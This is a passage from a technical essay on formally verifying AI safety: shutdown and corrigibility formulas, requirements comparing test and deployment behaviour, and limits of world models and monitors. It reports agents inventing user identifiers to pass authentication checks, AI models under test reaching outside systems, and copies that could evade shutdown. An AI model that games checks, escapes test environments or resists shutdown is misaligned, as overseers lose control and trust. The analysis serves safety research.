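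The remedy is to pair the copies before abstracting them. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any safety hyperproperty whose violations can be shown with at most k runs is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. For the two workers, predicate abstraction with n₁ = n₂ is then enough. If the two numbers are equal and at least 2, both copies count down and the numbers stay equal. If both are 1, both copies go to done. So no reachable abstract state has one copy busy and the other done, which proves the requirement for jobs of every length.

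Output bounds for neural networks have the same weakness. Suppose a network computes 0.5x whether or not it is being tested. For x between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 0.5. A model that keeps only this interval allows two runs on the same x to differ by 0.5. Dividing the range of x into smaller cells shrinks this difference but doesn't remove it. A tool that directly bounds the difference between two copies of the network with the same x can show that the difference is 0. A narrow output interval can still prove robustness, which Finkbeiner also counts as a hyperproperty, because robustness requires only that small disturbances have small effects.

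*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) describes the general difficulty for programs developed in stages. The intermediate stages are easier to write if they leave choices open, but a secrecy requirement of this kind forbids open choices. A language model adds choices of its own because it samples its words at random, so it can answer the same prompt in two ways within the same setting. The system itself then violates "same task, same output", unless the random numbers count as part of the task.

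The model's outputs may also be less detailed than the system's. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) treats the case in which a program and its compiled version have different kinds of traces. Subset-closed hyperproperties still transfer, but possibly in a weaker form, which for secrecy means that the program may reveal certain things. For example, if a model records only whether an agent complies or refuses, a proof shows that the agent's decision is the same in tests and deployment, but its wording could still differ. A model may also leave out timing. Clarkson and colleagues give a program that counts a secret number down to 0, much as the worker does with n. Its outputs reveal nothing, but anyone who can time it learns the number.

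### Formal requirements for shutdown

The formula AG(stop → AF halted) holds vacuously in a system that prevents its operator from ever requesting a stop, so a specification also needs a formula requiring that stop requests remain possible.

AG EF halted is the usual candidate, but it does not specify who makes the choices that lead to the halt. Both busy(1) and busy(2) have one step to stopped and another that continues the job. If the operator chooses between these steps, the operator can always force a stop, because every job either starts at busy(1) or passes through busy(2). If the worker chooses, P4 is still true, but the operator cannot force a stop. The formula with ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ is true in the first case and false in the second.

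Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues set out a broader notion in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent

- tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off,
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers,
- repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them,
- preserves its programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, even when it creates new subsystems.

The first and third conditions are universal liveness requirements, or safety requirements if they come with a deadline. The fourth is the game formula, in which "halted" must cover every subsystem the agent has started. Otherwise, the formula can hold in a model that tracks only the original process while a copy keeps running elsewhere.

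The second condition compares runs, because whether an agent has manipulated its operator depends on what the operator would otherwise have decided. A requirement borrowed from secrecy, that the agent's behaviour never affect whether the operator asks for a stop, is too strong because an honest report of a fault should make a stop more likely. Security researchers met a similar problem with password checkers, which have to reveal whether a guess was right. Clarkson and colleagues handle it by comparing only pairs of runs that agree on the permitted information. For an agent, that information would be its truthful reports, so the formula needs a label for truthfulness.

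Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) works on the agent's objectives instead of its runs. It gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, starting with deference to the human and then keeping the off switch usable. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned each objective with a small error. He also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although certification is possible over a finite horizon. These theorems concern a mathematical game between an agent and a human. Applying them to a deployed agent requires showing that the game describes the agent's situation, including every way the agent can affect the switch.

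### Thirty requirements for agent systems

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives requirements for systems in which a host agent receives a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, hands these to tools or other agents and combines the results. Sixteen formulas describe the host agent, and fourteen describe the life of a single sub-task, from CREATED to an end state such as COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED. The formulas fall into three groups by logical form.

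| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| universal, safety | 13 | the host agent calls an outside tool or agent only if it has passed validation |
| universal, liveness | 15 | every user request eventually gets a response |
| existential | 2 | the host agent can reach a state in which it replies |

Twenty-eight of the 30 formulas hold in the system whenever they hold in a model that simulates it. None of the formulas contains a probability, compares runs, or requires that an operator can always stop the system.

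The fifteen liveness formulas are the harder half to prove. One requires every sub-task to end eventually. But a failed sub-task can go through RETRY SCHEDULED and DISPATCHING back to IN PROGRESS and fail again. A model that records only these states contains this loop, so the formula is false in that model. The proof needs the number of retries left, either as part of the state or as a rank.

Some of the liveness formulas also conflict with stopping. One requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to reach IN PROGRESS eventually. Another formula makes CANCELED permanent, and Allegrini and colleagues let a user cancel a sub-task "at various points in its lifecycle". If DISPATCHING is one of those points, cancelling there makes the first formula false, and an engineer who changes the system to satisfy that formula removes the user's chance to cancel there. The formula should also accept CANCELED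 as an outcome, as the formula about sub-tasks ending does.

Eight of the safety formulas depend on single steps, and five of these use AX. Two of the five require ERROR and CANCELED to be permanent. They survive stuttering because a condition that always carries over to the next step, from every reachable state, stays true for ever once it is true. The other three AX formulas require a sub-task to leave its state at the very next step. In a stuttering quotient they can be true even though the real sub-task waits for several steps. The three formulas without AX refer to the previous state. One requires that a sub-task be COMPLETED only if its previous state was IN PROGRESS. Read literally, this is false of any sub-task that stays COMPLETED for two steps, so "previous" has to mean the last different state.

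The two existential formulas are weaker than their English versions. Allegrini and colleagues write that it is "always possible" to reach a state in which the host agent replies, but their formula, EF reply, requires only that such a state be reachable from the initial state. A system that may either reply at once or hang forever satisfies it. The formula that matches the English sentence is AG EF reply.

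### Labels and translated specifications

The preservation theorems assume that states are already labelled and that related states have the same labels, so an ordinary abstraction may merge two states only if both are harmful or neither is. A payment is easy to label because a program can record it, but harm often depends on facts outside the recorded state, such as whether the person who receives a file is entitled to it. In those cases no function of the state computes the label, and the model has to use a recorded property instead.

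Allegrini and colleagues make such a replacement openly. They define a trustworthy tool as one that has passed a validation module, which they assume exists and works correctly. A proof then shows that the host agent calls only tools that passed, but whether those tools are safe depends on the module.

An agent can also make a replacement label true when the fact it stands for is false. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Those runs met the monitor's definition of "authenticated" without the authentication that people cared about.

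Errors also arise when someone turns an English requirement into a formal one. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translate task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2%. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report syntactic correctness above 90%, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

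These figures are a poor guide to the error rate of current models. The benchmark covers planning problems instead of temporal formulas, and the survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "Very Low", the lowest grade. The asymmetry between syntax and meaning matters more than the exact numbers, because a model checker accepts any well-formed formula. A wrong formula that is too strict fails the check and somebody investigates, but one that is too weak passes, as EF reply would in place of AG EF reply.

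The engineer can catch some errors of the second kind by also checking the formula on small systems that should violate it. For example, a system that can either reply or hang would have exposed the error in EF reply, because it satisfies that formula. This check does not prove that a translation is right, but it works without a correct formula to compare against.

### Channels that the model leaves out

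*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers should supply a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof holds relative to the world model, so a universal requirement carries over to the world only if the model over-approximates the world.

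An over-approximating world model is not enough to show that shutdown always remains possible (AG EF halted), because the model may include a step to a halted state that the real system lacks. Proving this property also requires the model to include must transitions, which are steps guaranteed to exist in the real system, or moves that the operator is guaranteed to have.

For language-model agents, such proofs do not yet carry over from the model to the world. According to Dantas and colleagues, no system gives formally grounded, task-level safety guarantees for agents' plans. In one approach, a language model turns a plan into a transition system, which a model checker then examines. GPT-5 reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.3% at judging whether plans conform. But the meaning of the transition systems it generated was not verified, and the transfer theorems depend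 on that step.

The check also cannot reveal a step missing from the model. Counterexample-guided refinement only removes runs, so behaviour that the first model lacks stays missing. If the model of a test environment contains no route to the internet, AG ¬outside is true of the model even if the real environment has such a route. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI models under test had reached real outside systems from misconfigured test environments.

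An engineer can restore soundness by adding a state for "anything else", with steps to and from every other state, as the grid models of controllers do for positions outside the grid. Adding this state alone makes nearly every safety requirement false in the model. To delete a step from "anything else", the engineer needs a reason the step cannot happen, for example that the machine has no network card or that the payment service rejects requests without a signed approval. Each reason is a claim about hardware, software or people that somebody has to test or enforce outside the model.
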